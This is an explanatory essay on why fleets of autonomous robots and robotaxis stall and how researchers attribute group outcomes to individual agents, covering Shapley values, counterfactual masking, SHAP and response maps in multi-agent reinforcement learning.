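That message disclosed the car's safety state to the passenger but didn't identify the fault. Customer service told a passenger that the network had failed, according to *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026), from the Chinese news site FintecDaily. 凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026) gives more detail, though it names no source. It says that the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud platform, which triggered their "minimal risk" strategy of stopping on the spot. In September, when the service had resumed in some outer districts, FintecDaily reported that Baidu had still not disclosed the specific cause.

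If the account is correct, each car would have stopped even if it had been the only robotaxi in Wuhan. The reason one car stopped would then explain all the others, except any stuck behind another car, and the size of the stall would depend simply on how many cars lost the connection. The remedy would also differ from San Francisco's, since extra remote staff wouldn't help cars that can't reach them. A draft of China's mandatory safety standard, which 凤凰网科技 describes, requires a car to find a reasonable course of action on its own when communication is unstable or remote assistance fails.

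Engineers use the term "minimal risk condition" for the state that a vehicle should reach when it can't continue its trip, which in practice often means standing still. But a stationary car on a ring road is a hazard. Smith has argued for four years that the industry's standard definition needs a minimum level of safety. *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) also calls for rethinking the concept.

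San Francisco had another stall on 4 July 2026, this time with more direct interaction between the cars. SFist's *Passenger Films Waymo Driving Through Lit Firework, Another Empty Robotaxi Catches Fire* (2026) relays a newspaper report that, after the fireworks, other robotaxis queued behind a disabled Waymo at a street corner instead of driving round it. Human drivers slowly realised that the robotaxis weren't going to move and overtook them one by one. ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) reported that dozens of Waymos were stranded that night, and that some ran out of power and needed towing.

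The stationary car in front was the immediate cause of the cars in that line stopping, and they in turn stopped the cars behind them. Why they didn't overtake is unknown. They may have classified the line as ordinary traffic, or they may have been waiting for advice. Waymo attributed the disruption to "extreme traffic congestion", which is a condition outside the cars and doesn't reveal their internal states. The changes made after December wouldn't obviously have helped, because they deal with dark signals.

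San Francisco's mayor asked the state in July for standards on robotaxis during major events and emergencies. In August, the California Public Utilities Commission approved an expansion of Waymo's service in *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026), but its staff's review made no finding on why the cars had stopped in December. San Diego's transit agency had cited the December blackout in objecting that the cars might block its buses and trolleys. Commission staff ruled the objection out of scope and noted that the Department of Motor Vehicles is responsible for safe operation on public roads. Their review did cover how Waymo protects riders during disruptions, and they had asked the company for more detail on those procedures.

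### Robots that share their alarm

In the San Francisco blackout, each car reported its uncertainty to a central office but not to nearby cars. *Collective Conditioned Reflex* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) does the opposite, with robots in simulated teams passing a measure of their own trouble directly to their neighbours. The design is based on schools of fish, in which the fish that meet a predator turn first and the others react to them.

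The measure is called an emergency score. Each robot has a model of how it should move if nothing disturbs it. From its last state and action, the model predicts its present state $\hat{s}_t^i$, which includes its position and velocity. The score of robot $i$ is the squared difference between this prediction and the actual state:

$$E_t^i = \lVert \hat{s}_t^i - s_t^i \rVert^2.$$

A robot that hits an obstacle it couldn't detect ends up somewhere other than where it was predicted to be, so its score jumps. The robot averages its score over the last few steps and sends the average to every robot in communication range, where it becomes another input to the policy.

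During training, the scores also change the reward. Robot $i$ receives an extra reward for each other robot $j$:

$$R^i(j) = \lambda\,(E_j - E_i)\,\frac{h_i(j)}{1 + d_{ij}},$$

where $d_{ij}$ is the distance between the two, $h_i(j)$ is how much further from $j$'s position robot $i$ has just moved, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of safety against speed. Take a robot with a score of 0.1 that is 4 units away from one with a score of 2.1. With $\lambda = 30$, the value used in the tests, moving half a unit away earns it $30 \times 2 \times 0.5 / 5 = 6$, and moving half a unit closer costs it 6. Robots therefore learn to keep away from those in trouble and to approach those that are safer than they are, without knowing what the danger is.

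He and colleagues tested the design in a simple flat simulation with three dangers: an obstacle that robots can sense only by hitting it, and areas of turbulence and of strong wind that they can sense only from inside. They added the design to three MARL algorithms. For comparison, they also trained each algorithm unchanged and with a plain penalty for every step in danger. The table gives averages over the three algorithms.

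| Danger | Measure | Unchanged | With penalty | With shared scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden obstacle | Time in danger | 50% | 29% | 18% |
| | Robots that succeed | 24% | 52% | 64% |
| Turbulence | Time in danger | 51% | 46% | 23% |
| | Robots that succeed | 97% | 63% | 74% |
| Strong wind | Time in danger | 21% | 23% | 18% |
| | Robots that succeed | 76% | 77% | 81% |

The design reduced time in danger in eight of the nine combinations, compared with the unchanged algorithms. The exception was one algorithm in strong wind, where time in danger rose from 12% to 16%. The reduction was largest for the hidden obstacle. In the run that He and colleagues illustrate, robots without the design kept hitting the obstacle and backing off, whereas with it only the first two hit the obstacle and the others steered clear without ever sensing it. In turbulence, robots trained to avoid trouble reached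 the target less often than those that flew through the rough area, nearly all of which arrived.

The followers may have made the detour because they received the leaders' alarm, or because they learned to react to the way the leaders bounce back, since they also observe the distances and directions to the other robots. The tests can't separate these explanations because He and colleagues introduced the shared input and the new reward together. An engineer could check by setting the incoming scores to zero in the trained team. If the followers then hit the obstacle, the scores caused the detour. The engineer would at least know which variable to change, which is harder to tell from the activations of an ordinary trained policy.

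The score measures surprise rather than danger, so a harmless gust raises it if the model didn't predict the gust, and a hazard that the model predicts correctly does not. The two are still related. The extra reward depends on differences between the robots' scores, so it disappears when every robot has the same score. In a citywide blackout, most cars would have similar scores, which would give them little indication of where to go. The design suits a danger in one place that some robots meet before others, such as a disabled car at a street corner with a line forming behind it.

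## Which robot made the difference?

When a disabled car holds up a line of robotaxis, the cause is easy to identify. It is usually harder to tell which robot is responsible for a group result, because what one robot contributes depends on what the others do. In a hypothetical warehouse, robot A lifts boxes off the shelves, and robots B and C carry them to the loading bay. No robot can deliver anything alone. A delivers 60 boxes an hour with either B or C, but B and C deliver none without A. All three together deliver only 90, because A can't lift fast enough to keep both carriers busy.

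### The Shapley value

To divide credit for the 90 boxes by Shapley value, an engineer lists every order in which the robots could join the team and averages what each robot adds. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced the method in 1953.

| Order of joining | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0 | 60 | 30 |
| A, C, B | 0 | 30 | 60 |
| B, A, C | 60 | 0 | 30 |
| B, C, A | 90 | 0 | 0 |
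| C, A, B | 60 | 30 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 90 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 50 | 20 | 20 |

For a team $N$ of $n$ robots, let $v(S)$ be the result that a subset $S$ of them achieves. The Shapley value of robot $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

The bracket contains what robot $i$ adds to the subset, and the fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the robots in that subset join before robot $i$. B adds boxes to only two subsets. It adds 60 to A alone, with a weight of 1/6, and 30 to A and C together, with a weight of 1/3, for a weighted total of $10 + 10 = 20$.

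The Shapley shares always add up to the team's result. Robots that contribute equally receive equal shares, and a robot that adds nothing to any subset receives nothing. A robot's share also depends only on what it adds, and never falls when that amount rises. Only the Shapley value meets all these conditions, according to a 1985 theorem that *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024) relies on. The conditions define a fair division, which may not describe how the boxes reached the loading bay.

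### Removing one robot at a time

A simpler test is to remove one robot from the full team and measure how many fewer boxes the team delivers. It delivers 90 fewer without A, 30 fewer without B, and 30 fewer without C. Each figure is correct, but they add up to 150, more than the full team delivered, because the test counts a box more than once if robots delivered it together.

The same methods can divide blame if $v$ measures harm. Suppose the four delivery robots that wait for one another at a crossing cause a delay of 20 minutes. If any one of them is removed, the robot waiting for it can move, and the jam clears. The removal test assigns each robot all 20 minutes, or 80 minutes in total, while the Shapley value assigns each robot 5.

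Removal can also miss a cause. If two robots break down one behind the other in a narrow aisle, towing either one alone leaves the aisle blocked. Both robots then score zero on the test, although together they caused the whole delay. The Shapley value splits the delay equally between them.

### The cost of trying every subset

An exact Shapley value requires the result for every subset of robots, and each additional robot doubles the number of subsets. Twenty robots form 1,048,576 subsets. When chance affects the outcome, each subset must also be run many times.

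Sampling reduces the work. An engineer draws a random order, runs the robots that come before robot $i$ with and without robot $i$, and averages the difference over many draws. With 1,000 draws for each of 20 robots, this takes 40,000 runs. The engineer has to draw orders rather than subsets, because drawing every subset equally often would give the warehouse robots 52.5, 22.5 and 22.5 boxes, which add up to 97.5.

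Earlier researchers had used Shapley values to distribute rewards during multi-agent training. In *Collective eXplainable AI*, Heuillet, Couthouis and Díaz-Rodríguez (2021) used them to explain teams that were already trained. In their first task, three simulated predators chase a faster prey. Although the predators had the same speed and training method, some caught the prey much more often than others, and their Shapley values followed the same order as their catches. Shapley values estimated by sampling differed from the exact ones by 5% on average. When the predators were given different speeds, the fastest received the most credit and the slowest almost none.

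In their second task, Harvest, six agents must collect apples without stripping the trees bare. One agent had a Shapley value near zero, and when the researchers watched the runs, they saw it wander without picking anything. After they deleted it from the simulation, the team's reward stayed at about 450 and the other agents' shares hardly changed. This is good evidence, because the Shapley values predicted the result of an intervention that was not used to calculate them.

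The computation took about ten hours for five agents with 1,000 samples each. Five agents form only 32 subsets, so most of that time went to repeated runs to average out chance.

Mahjoub, de Kock and colleagues (2023), in *Efficiently Quantifying Individual Agent Importance in Cooperative MARL*, return to removing one agent at a time, but do so at every step of a run. They copy the simulator once per agent, make that agent do nothing for one step in its copy, and record the drop in the team's reward. An agent's importance is the average drop:

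$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(r^t - r^t_{-i}\right),$$

where $r^t$ is the team's reward at step $t$ and $r^t_{-i}$ the reward when agent $i$ does nothing. The cost grows only in proportion to the number of agents. With 20 agents, exact Shapley values took about two hours for a single step.

On a foraging task and a simulated warehouse with four robots, the importance scores correlated strongly with Shapley values and with each agent's individual rewards, which the agents never received. In the warehouse, this agreement partly results from the setup, because the team earns a reward only when a robot completes a delivery, and making that robot pause at that moment removes exactly the reward it earned. The comparison covers one step at a time, so a robot that cleared the aisle ten steps earlier gets no credit.

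Other shortcuts move further from the original definition. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026), on training teams of software agents, masks one agent in a recorded run and treats the change in the result as an approximate Shapley value. This is a removal test, and its scores need not add up to the result. In *MARS-RA* (2026), a model that processes images and text compares the contributions of agents in embodied teams, and a statistical procedure turns the comparisons into scores. The paper does not claim that these scores match true Shapley values in practice, and they summarise the model's assessments of who contributed.

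### What it means to remove a robot

In the warehouse example, "A and C without B" could mean that B is out of the building, switched off in the aisle, or driving about at random. If B is out of the building, A and C deliver 60 boxes. If B is blocking the aisle, they might deliver only 40. Removing B then lowers the team's total by 50 boxes instead of 30, although B did the same work in the original run.

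Heuillet and colleagues compared three substitutes for a missing agent: no action, random actions, and the actions of another agent in the subset. The choice greatly affected the values. In Harvest, values based on no action differed from those based on another agent's actions by an average of 73 reward units, nearly as much as an equal share of the team's 450 units (75). Random actions and another agent's actions gave more similar values, about 20 units apart.

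Heuillet and colleagues recommend substitutes that take no action as the most faithful choice. They found lower Shapley values with moving substitutes and attribute this to the damage those substitutes do, for example by killing trees. But more harmful substitutes should raise the total, because exact Shapley values add up to the reward of the full team minus the reward of a team made up entirely of substitutes. A more likely reason is that moving substitutes also pick some apples, which leaves less for the real agents to add.

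Simulating a robot's absence by having it take no action also has flaws. Mahjoub and colleagues point out that an idle agent still obstructs others and still appears in their observations. Some simulators don't offer an idle action. Trained policies add another problem, because the remaining robots may never have met a motionless teammate in training. If they handle it badly, the drop in performance reflects their inexperience as well as the missing robot's contribution.

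The right substitute depends on what the engineer wants to know. Removing the robot measures the value of having it at all, which matters for deciding how many to buy. Replacing its actions with random ones shows how much the team depends on it choosing well. An accident investigator would usually want to know what would have happened if the robot had acted competently, so the substitute should be a competent policy. Readers therefore need to know the substitute to interpret an importance score.

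### Importance from moment to moment

A Shapley value of this kind is an average over many runs, and Heuillet and colleagues acknowledge that it can't explain a particular run or action. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) sorts explanation methods by whether they address a whole policy, one sequence of events or a single action. When a fleet stalls, investigators need the second kind, to explain the sequence of events that led to the stall.

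*Understanding Individual Agent Importance in Multi-Agent System via Counterfactual Reasoning* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) scores the importance of every agent at every step. The method trains a second policy, called a masking agent, for each original agent. At each step, the masking agent either lets the original agent act normally or replaces its action with a random one. Masking agents are rewarded for randomising as many actions as possible while keeping the team's total reward close to its original level. They learn not to randomise an action when it matters to the team's reward, so a low probability of masking indicates high importance. The method needs the agents' observations and actions, but not access to their networks.

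Chen and colleagues tested it on seven simulated tasks: three battles from the video game StarCraft, two football scenarios and two navigation tasks. To measure fidelity, they randomised the action of the agent ranked most important at each step and compared the change in reward with the change from randomising an agent picked by chance:

$$\text{fidelity} = \frac{|R_e - R_o|}{|R_r - R_o|}.$$

Here $R_o$ is the original reward, $R_e$ the reward after randomising the top-ranked agent, and $R_r$ the reward after randomising an agent chosen at random. A score of 1 means the ranking is no better than guessing. The masking method scored highest on all seven tasks, beating three earlier methods by 11% to 118%. In the largest battle, with 27 agents against 30 opponents, the earlier methods scored close to or below 1.

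The fidelity test favours the method because it uses the same kind of disturbance as the training. Two other tests are more independent. In the first, the researchers added noise to the top-ranked agent's observations. The team lost more reward when the method chose the agent than when earlier methods did. In the largest battle the average loss was 1.41, against 0.48 for the best alternative. In the second, they replaced some of the top-ranked agent's actions with actions recorded in successful runs. In one football scenario this raised the reward by 1.44, against 0.07 for the best alternative.

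The rankings also highlighted behaviour that is easy to overlook. At first, the important agents in the large battle were those on the flanks, which spread out to half-surround the enemy. In football, the top rank moved from the player with the ball to the one running to receive it, and then to the one who scored.

However, these scores have no sign. Both the training and the fidelity measure use the size of the change in reward, so an agent that ruins the result can rank as high as one that rescues it. The method can direct an investigator to a robot and a moment, but it can't show whether the robot helped or hurt, so identifying a faulty robot takes other evidence.

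In *MAGIC-MASK*, Maliha and Hougen (2025) also randomise actions, but they look for the moments that matter across several agents at once. Their agents share lists of situations they have already disturbed, so they don't all test the same ones.

### What a share leaves out

The main objection to all these methods is that they show which robots mattered and by how much, but not why a robot acted as it did or which interaction carried the effect. At the crossing, they assign each robot 5 of the 20 minutes, and those equal shares don't show the loop.

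The warehouse numbers have the same limitation. The Shapley values would still be 50, 20 and 20 if all three robots could lift and carry, each delivery took two robots, and only A could open the door to the loading bay. In that case the remedy might be to leave the door open, whereas in the original example a second lifter would raise output.

Defenders can reply that a share was never meant to describe a mechanism, and that it is still useful for showing where to look. In Harvest, for example, the wandering agent's low value led the researchers to watch it and find out what it was doing. The objection is strongest when the shares are equal, as at the crossing, because equal shares don't show where to look.

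In *Understanding Action Effects through Instrumental Empowerment in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Selmonaj, Štrupl and colleagues (2025) address part of the objection by measuring how a robot's action affects its teammates' decisions. "Instrumental empowerment" is their term for the influence one agent can have on the later actions of others. Their method needs no reward, only the probabilities that each policy assigns to its possible actions. These probabilities are part of the robots' decision state, which reward-based methods leave out.

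The main measure is certainty. If agent $j$ has $|\mathcal{A}_j|$ possible actions and chooses action $a$ with probability $\pi_j(a)$, its certainty is

$$\log|\mathcal{A}_j| + \sum_a \pi_j(a)\log \pi_j(a).$$

A robot's certainty about its action is zero when all actions are equally likely and highest when it is sure of one. Suppose a robot is equally likely to go in any of four directions, and a teammate then opens a door. If the robot now has an 85% chance of heading for the door and a 5% chance of going in each other direction, its certainty has risen from 0 to about 1.15 bits. The method credits the teammate with this increase. To separate the effects of robots that move at the same time, it applies their moves one by one in random orders and averages the results, much as in a Shapley value.

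Selmonaj and colleagues checked whether greater certainty went along with higher value, as estimated by the critics from training:

- In a foraging task, three agents had to surround an apple and load it together. Over 500 runs, agents that made their teammates more certain generally also raised the estimated value. In one example, an agent took up a position below the apple, which made it clearer to the others where to go.
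- In a game of tag, approaching predators made the prey more certain of its next move while its estimated value fell. The prey presumably had little choice but to flee.
- In simulated football, teammates made the player with the ball more decisive just before one goal. Over 50 matches, neither teammates nor opponents had a noticeable average effect on that player's certainty or estimated value.

Greater certainty can therefore be good or bad for a robot, and you have to know the task to tell which. The method also assumes that each move changes only the state of the robot that makes it, which is false when two robots collide or lift something together.

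Triantafyllou and colleagues start from a recorded run and examine how one alternative action would have changed the outcome. The action can affect the outcome by altering the surroundings directly or by altering what the agents do later. To isolate the effect through the agents, they keep the original action in the model but give every agent the later actions it would have taken after the alternative. They attribute the rest of the total effect to the surroundings and use Shapley values to divide the agents' part among the agents.

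In one example from Triantafyllou and colleagues, a clinician and an AI system treat a simulated patient with sepsis, and the treatment fails. If the clinician had overridden the AI's advice at step 10, the treatment would have succeeded with an estimated probability of 82%. About 46% of this effect would have come through later decisions by the clinician and the AI, and about 54% through the patient's condition. Blame depends on what an agent could have foreseen as well as on what it caused. Triantafyllou and colleagues therefore suggest that the clinician might bear only 73.5% of the blame for the action, because nobody could expect the clinician to predict how the AI would respond afterwards.

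In their other test, a language model directs two simulated robots that deliver objects. The researchers made one robot pick up a green object instead of a pink one, and the language model responded by sending that robot to a different destination. Yet the language model's share of the agents' part was zero, and the robot's was 100%. The calculation gives the robot the movements it would have made after the new instruction, but doesn't credit the instruction that produced them. So a method designed to trace effects through agents can omit a link that an engineer would want to know about.

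The results also depend on a causal model of the team and its surroundings, including an assumption about how chance affects each outcome. Records can't fully confirm such a model, because models that fit the same records can make different predictions about what would have happened otherwise. Triantafyllou and colleagues acknowledge that real systems often violate assumptions of this kind.

*Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) instead assigns credit from the structure of a single actual run. One experiment compares its scores with Shapley values for three language-model agents that solve separate parts of a medical question. Because these agents do not interact, agreement between the two measures would be only weak evidence that they also agree for teams whose results depend on interaction.

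Tracing an effect from one robot to the next doesn't explain why each robot chose its action. The Shapley formula can also help explain this if we treat the robot's inputs as the players, as in SHAP and in *ReShap* (2026), which applies the idea to reinforcement learning.

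## What does a trained robot respond to, and how does that shape the group?

SHAP finds what one input adds to a robot's action by comparing the network's output with and without that input. A network can't run with an input missing, so SHAP substitutes values from other recorded moments, known as background samples, and averages the outputs.

Suppose a robot turns at 34 degrees a second when a predator is on its left and a neighbour is close by, and its average turn rate over the background samples is 2. If the network receives only the predator's true position, the average output is 26. If it receives only the neighbour's, the average is 6. The predator's position adds 24 when it is supplied first and 28 when it is supplied second, so its SHAP value is the average, 26. The neighbour's value, calculated the same way, is 6. The two values add up to 32, the difference between this turn rate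 and the background average.

SHAP values depend on how the method fills in missing inputs. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) distinguishes "interventional" SHAP, which draws the missing values without regard to the remaining inputs, from "conditional" SHAP, which draws only values that fit them. If two inputs always agree and the network reads only one of them, the interventional version gives that one all the credit, while the conditional version splits the credit equally because knowing either input reveals the other. Interventional SHAP is therefore the better guide to what a network uses, but some researchers reject it because it can present the network with scenes that never occur.

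The quantity that SHAP divides also matters. In *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025) distinguish an agent's behaviour (the actions it picks) from the outcomes of those actions and from predictions of those outcomes. They argue that earlier work often confused the three and never explained outcomes. In a flock, each robot's turns are behaviour, and the flock is an outcome.

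### Prey with no reward for grouping

In *Unveiling Complex Collective Behaviors from Simple Rewards*, Mi, Li, Li and Zhao use a two-step framework to try to explain how a robot's observations shape its behaviour, and how that behaviour shapes the group's. They apply it to simulations of a predator-prey chase and a cooperative task in which robots fill a shape.

In the chase, a prey receives −1 when a predator touches it, and the predator receives +1. Both receive a small penalty for accelerating and turning, $0.01|a_F| + 0.1|a_R|$, where $a_F$ is the forward acceleration and $a_R$ the turning rate. In a version with walls, the penalty for touching one is 0.1. The reward has no term for other prey.

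This reward comes from *Predator-prey survival pressure is sufficient to evolve swarming behaviors* (Li, Li and Zhao, 2023), an earlier study by three of the four researchers. They trained 3 predators and 10 prey together for 2,000 episodes, then ran the trained policy with 50 prey. Each agent observes its own position, velocity and heading, and the relative positions and headings of up to six prey and six predators. During training, the average distance from a prey to its nearest neighbour fell from 22% to 19% of the longest possible distance in the arena. Alignment between neighbours rose from 0.65 to about 0.82, on a scale where 1 means identical headings and random headings give about 0.64. Prey that trained without predators showed neither change.

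Li and colleagues removed the predators after training to check whether the prey lined up simply because they were all fleeing the same predator. The prey still lined up, although they had needed predators to learn the behaviour.

### From observation to turning

Mi and colleagues applied SHAP to the observations of 50 prey over 500 time steps, with 100 background samples. The relative position of the nearest predator had the strongest effect on turning. Acceleration hardly depended on any input.

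The finer rankings call for some caution. The open arena is the same in every direction, so the east–west and north–south parts of a predator's position should matter equally, yet their SHAP values differed. Mi and colleagues attribute this partly to the data, since successive observations in a run aren't independent. Unrealistic inputs may also contribute. The network receives the predators in order of distance, but replacing the "nearest" predator's position with one from another moment can put it further away than the second nearest, which never happened in training.

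To test whether the inputs cause the behaviour, the researchers retrained the policy with some inputs masked and tested it on 20 random seeds (numbers that fix the chance events in a run). The prey still aligned and formed groups without their neighbours' headings, but lost all coordination without relative positions. The paper doesn't specify whether the masked positions were those of predators, other prey or both. If they included predators, the result is less informative, because prey that can't locate a predator can't learn to avoid it.

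They tested acceleration differently, by leaving the trained policy as it was and fixing the acceleration at its maximum while the prey were running. The prey still formed compact groups.

### The trouble with retraining

The acceleration test changes the policy that SHAP analysed, whereas the masking test replaces it with a new one. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018) draw this distinction for prediction models in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*. Comparing a model with another trained without some input shows how much the training method relies on that input, which they call "algorithm reliance". They point out that this comparison doesn't measure how much either model relies on the input.

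Their measure for a single model, "model reliance", leaves the model alone and scrambles the input:

$$\text{model reliance} = \frac{\text{expected error with the input scrambled}}{\text{expected error with the input intact}}.$$

A value of 1 means the model doesn't rely on the input, and a value of 2 means scrambling the input doubles the error. The scrambled values come from other real cases, so each is realistic by itself, though the combination may not be.

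The original prey may therefore have used their neighbours' headings, although the retrained prey managed without them. An engineer could test this by replacing the true headings given to the original prey with ones recorded at other moments. If the prey still aligned, they didn't need the true headings.

There is still a reasonable case for retraining. A network that suddenly receives scrambled input may fail because the input is unfamiliar, even if the information in it was unimportant. Retraining lets the network adapt, which is why researchers in other fields use it to test explanations. According to *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* (2025), the standard procedure removes the inputs that an explanation ranks highest, retrains the model, and uses its new accuracy to judge the explanation. The paper also reports that this can mislead in tests on images, because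 the remaining parts of an image may reveal the object that the researchers meant to remove.

Something similar could happen with prey. Two prey that are close together usually have the same predator behind them, so a policy that turns away from predators would align them without any information about headings. The retrained prey may have learned such a policy even if the original prey copied their neighbours.

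The acceleration test avoids these problems, but it may have been easy to pass. Full acceleration is a small disadvantage compared with being caught. If the prey were already accelerating at close to the maximum, fixing their acceleration at the maximum would have changed almost nothing.

### The Agent Response Map

For the second step, Mi and colleagues place a virtual prey at a point in the arena, where the other agents can't see it, and calculate what it would observe there. They feed this observation to the trained network, record the output, and repeat the procedure across the arena. The resulting picture is their Agent Response Map. If $s_t$ is the state of the real agents at time $t$, and $o(\mathbf{p}, s_t)$ is what a prey at point $\mathbf{p}$ would observe, the map is

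$$A_t(\mathbf{p}) = \pi\bigl(o(\mathbf{p}, s_t)\bigr),$$

where $\pi$ is the policy. In the chase, the map shows the turning rate at each point.

The maps contained sharp lines that coincided with the boundary of the predators' Voronoi diagram, which divides an area into one cell per predator. Each cell contains the points nearest to its predator, so points on the boundary between two cells are equally far from both predators.

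A prey can get farther from the nearest predator by moving to the boundary. Suppose two predators stand at $(-1, 0)$ and $(1, 0)$, so that the boundary is the vertical line halfway between them. A prey at $(0.2, 0.5)$ is 0.94 units from the nearer predator. If it moves sideways to the boundary, the distance rises to 1.12. If it overshoots, the other predator becomes the nearer one and the prey has to turn back. Many prey that do this end up along the same line.

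Mi and colleagues support this account with two measurements. The turning rate changed abruptly at the boundary, where its gradient was about 40, compared with below 5 elsewhere. The real prey also moved as expected from the map, and settled at an average distance of about 0.05 from the boundary. When the predators moved, the prey fell behind the shifting boundary, then returned to it within 30 seconds of the predators stopping. They took longest to return when predators could move twice as fast as prey.

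The second measurement is much better evidence than the first, because the abrupt change could come from the format of the input. As the virtual prey crosses the boundary, the nearest and second-nearest predators swap places in the list that the network receives. This makes the input jump, so the output can jump too, even in an untrained network. A map of an untrained network would show how much of the gradient comes from training.

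For comparison, three rule-based models stayed about 0.10 from the boundary. These were the Vicsek model, Reynolds's boids, and a model by Couzin and colleagues in which agents avoid close neighbours, align with those further off and approach distant ones. After a sudden push, all three also strayed further from the boundary than the trained prey did. But the standard forms of these models have no predators, and the paper doesn't describe adding an escape rule. It would be fairer to compare the trained prey with prey that follow a one-line rule of fleeing the nearest predator. The example with two predators suggests that this rule might also bring prey to the boundary. If it did equally well, there would be little reason to say, as Mi and colleagues do, that the trained prey have implicitly learned the geometry of their surroundings.

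### Earlier maps of trained policies

Before Mi and colleagues made their map, Costa, Laan and colleagues (2020), in *Automated Discovery of Local Rules for Desired Collective-Level Behavior Through Reinforcement Learning*, plotted a trained policy's responses and related them to group patterns. Mi and colleagues' belief that their map is the first tool to reveal how agents coordinate their actions to produce collective behaviour is therefore too strong. Costa, Laan and colleagues trained simulated fish to form four patterns: a rotating ball, a tornado, and mills with a full or a hollow core. Unlike the prey, these fish were rewarded for the pattern itself during training.

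Their maps are centred on one fish and show how it responds to a neighbour at each position around it. In the rotating ball, a fish turns towards a neighbour more than 1.5 body lengths away and usually away from one closer than 1 body length. The tornado policy differs mainly in that fish move away from neighbours above and below them over a larger area, which stretches the group vertically. Fish in the two mills show almost none of this vertical repulsion, and the groups stay flat.

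Costa and colleagues could draw such maps because they had designed their network for it. The network has two parts with only eight inputs each. One takes in a single neighbour at a time and proposes a movement, and the other sets the weight given to that neighbour. A prey's policy takes in more than 40 numbers at once, so a response map describes the policy only for the arrangement of agents at one moment. But the map shows the response to the whole scene, and it works on a network that was not designed to be readable.

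*EnQuery* (2024) contains a similar map for a single robot. It places the robot in every free cell of a 25-centimetre grid and lets it turn on the spot until it settles in a direction. Mi and colleagues don't state the heading of their virtual prey, and their map may change with it, because whether a prey should turn left or right depends on which way it is facing. Letting the robot turn until it settles deals with this problem.

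### What an unseen robot leaves out

Making the virtual prey invisible prevents it from altering the scene being measured, but it also removes the feedback between robots that much emergent behaviour depends on. If an engineer placed a virtual robot at a crossing where four delivery robots wait for one another, the map would show that the virtual robot waits too, but not the loop of mutual waiting, because none of the four would be waiting for the virtual robot.

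This leaves open how much the prey's gathering depends on other prey. If each prey heads for the boundary regardless of the others, the group forms because they all respond to the same predators, much like the six separate objects that an outside force carries round in a circle. Running one prey alone with the predators would test this. If it settled as close to the boundary as prey do in a group of 50, the other prey would not be needed to explain the gathering.

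The available results suggest that both processes occur. Mi and colleagues report that, without predators, the prey stay aligned but don't draw closer together. The boundary exists only when there are predators, so it can explain why the prey gather but not why they align. In an arena without walls, the prey most likely align by responding to one another.

In the version with walls, the prey swirl round the arena. To separate the effect of the walls from that of the predators, Mi and colleagues set the nearest predator's relative position to zero in every prey's observation, which gave the prey no direction to flee in. The prey still swirled steadily and avoided the walls. This test used the original policy, so the retraining objection doesn't apply. The result is harder to interpret, because the observation also uses zeros for empty places in the list, so the prey may have responded as if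 no predator were there.

### Filling a shape

In the cooperative task, robots spread out to fill a target shape. A robot receives a reward of 1 if it is inside the shape, isn't colliding with anything, and is close to a weighted centre of the cells it can sense. Otherwise it receives 0. The last condition is meant to draw robots into empty areas. The researchers varied the shape during training, then examined a five-pointed star and a letter B, adding noise to the robots' observations for the B.

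This time the maps show the critic's estimates of future reward. At first, the estimates were highest in the empty middle of the shape. As robots filled it, the peak moved to the edge. Average estimates inside the shape started far above those outside and fell as the robots moved in. The pattern was similar for both shapes.

These maps explain less than those of the chase. In Beechey and colleagues' terms, a map of the critic explains a prediction, not the behaviour of the deployed robots, which act without the critic. A map of the policy's chosen movements would show whether the robots head for places with high critic values. The result is also less surprising, because the researchers designed the reward to favour empty areas inside the shape. It is still a useful check on the method, because it confirms that the critic learned the reward.

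### Evidence from physical robots

All the results reported by Mi and colleagues, Li and colleagues, and Costa and colleagues come from simulation. Mi and colleagues mention wheeled platforms that match the motion model of the shape task, but report no experiments with them.

*Probabilistic Energy Modeling Unifies Versatile Swarm Control* (2026) combines SHAP with real flights. Its trained policy flew groups of quadrotors indoors, outdoors and in woodland without GPS, and needed no retraining. The SHAP analysis covers the policy's attention weights, which set how much each neighbour counts. The SHAP values come from a simpler model that was fitted to predict these weights and accounts for about 62% of their variation. They therefore explain the simpler model, and only partly explain how the policy weights its neighbours. The flights show that the policy works on real robots, but they don't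 test the SHAP explanation.

### From an explanation to a better rule

*Learning from Evolution* (Kaiser, 2024) also tests an explanation by building something with it, using findings from an analysis of evolved networks to write new rules by hand. In the simulation, 20 robots roam an arena of black and white tiles and have to agree on which colour is more common. A robot announces its opinion for longer if it has seen more of the colour it favours. It then updates its opinion from four inputs: the share of neighbours that favour white, the number of messages received (up to four), the colour of the floor beneath it, and its own previous opinion.

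An evolutionary algorithm produced ten networks in separate runs. On the easy setting used for evolution, where 80% of the tiles have one colour, all ten always reached the right answer. Yet SHAP showed that messages from neighbours mattered most in seven networks, the floor colour in two, and the previous opinion in one. Fisher and colleagues warn about this situation, in which models that perform equally well use different information. The retraining objection therefore matters in practice, because a policy retrained without one input may well have adopted a different strategy.

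Kaiser also looked at the values that the inputs took during a run. The number of messages was nearly always at its maximum, so it told the robots little, and she left it out of her first rule. That rule is a weighted sum. With $w$ as the share of neighbours for white and $g$ as the floor colour (1 for white, 0 for black), a robot chooses white if

$$0.75\,w + 0.25\,g \ge 0.5.$$

The rule slightly favours white. If two of three neighbours report white, the robot chooses white whatever the floor colour, but if two of three report black, it chooses black only on a black tile. Her second rule removes this bias. A robot follows its neighbours if at least three-quarters of them agree and otherwise chooses the floor colour. If it has received no messages, it keeps its opinion.

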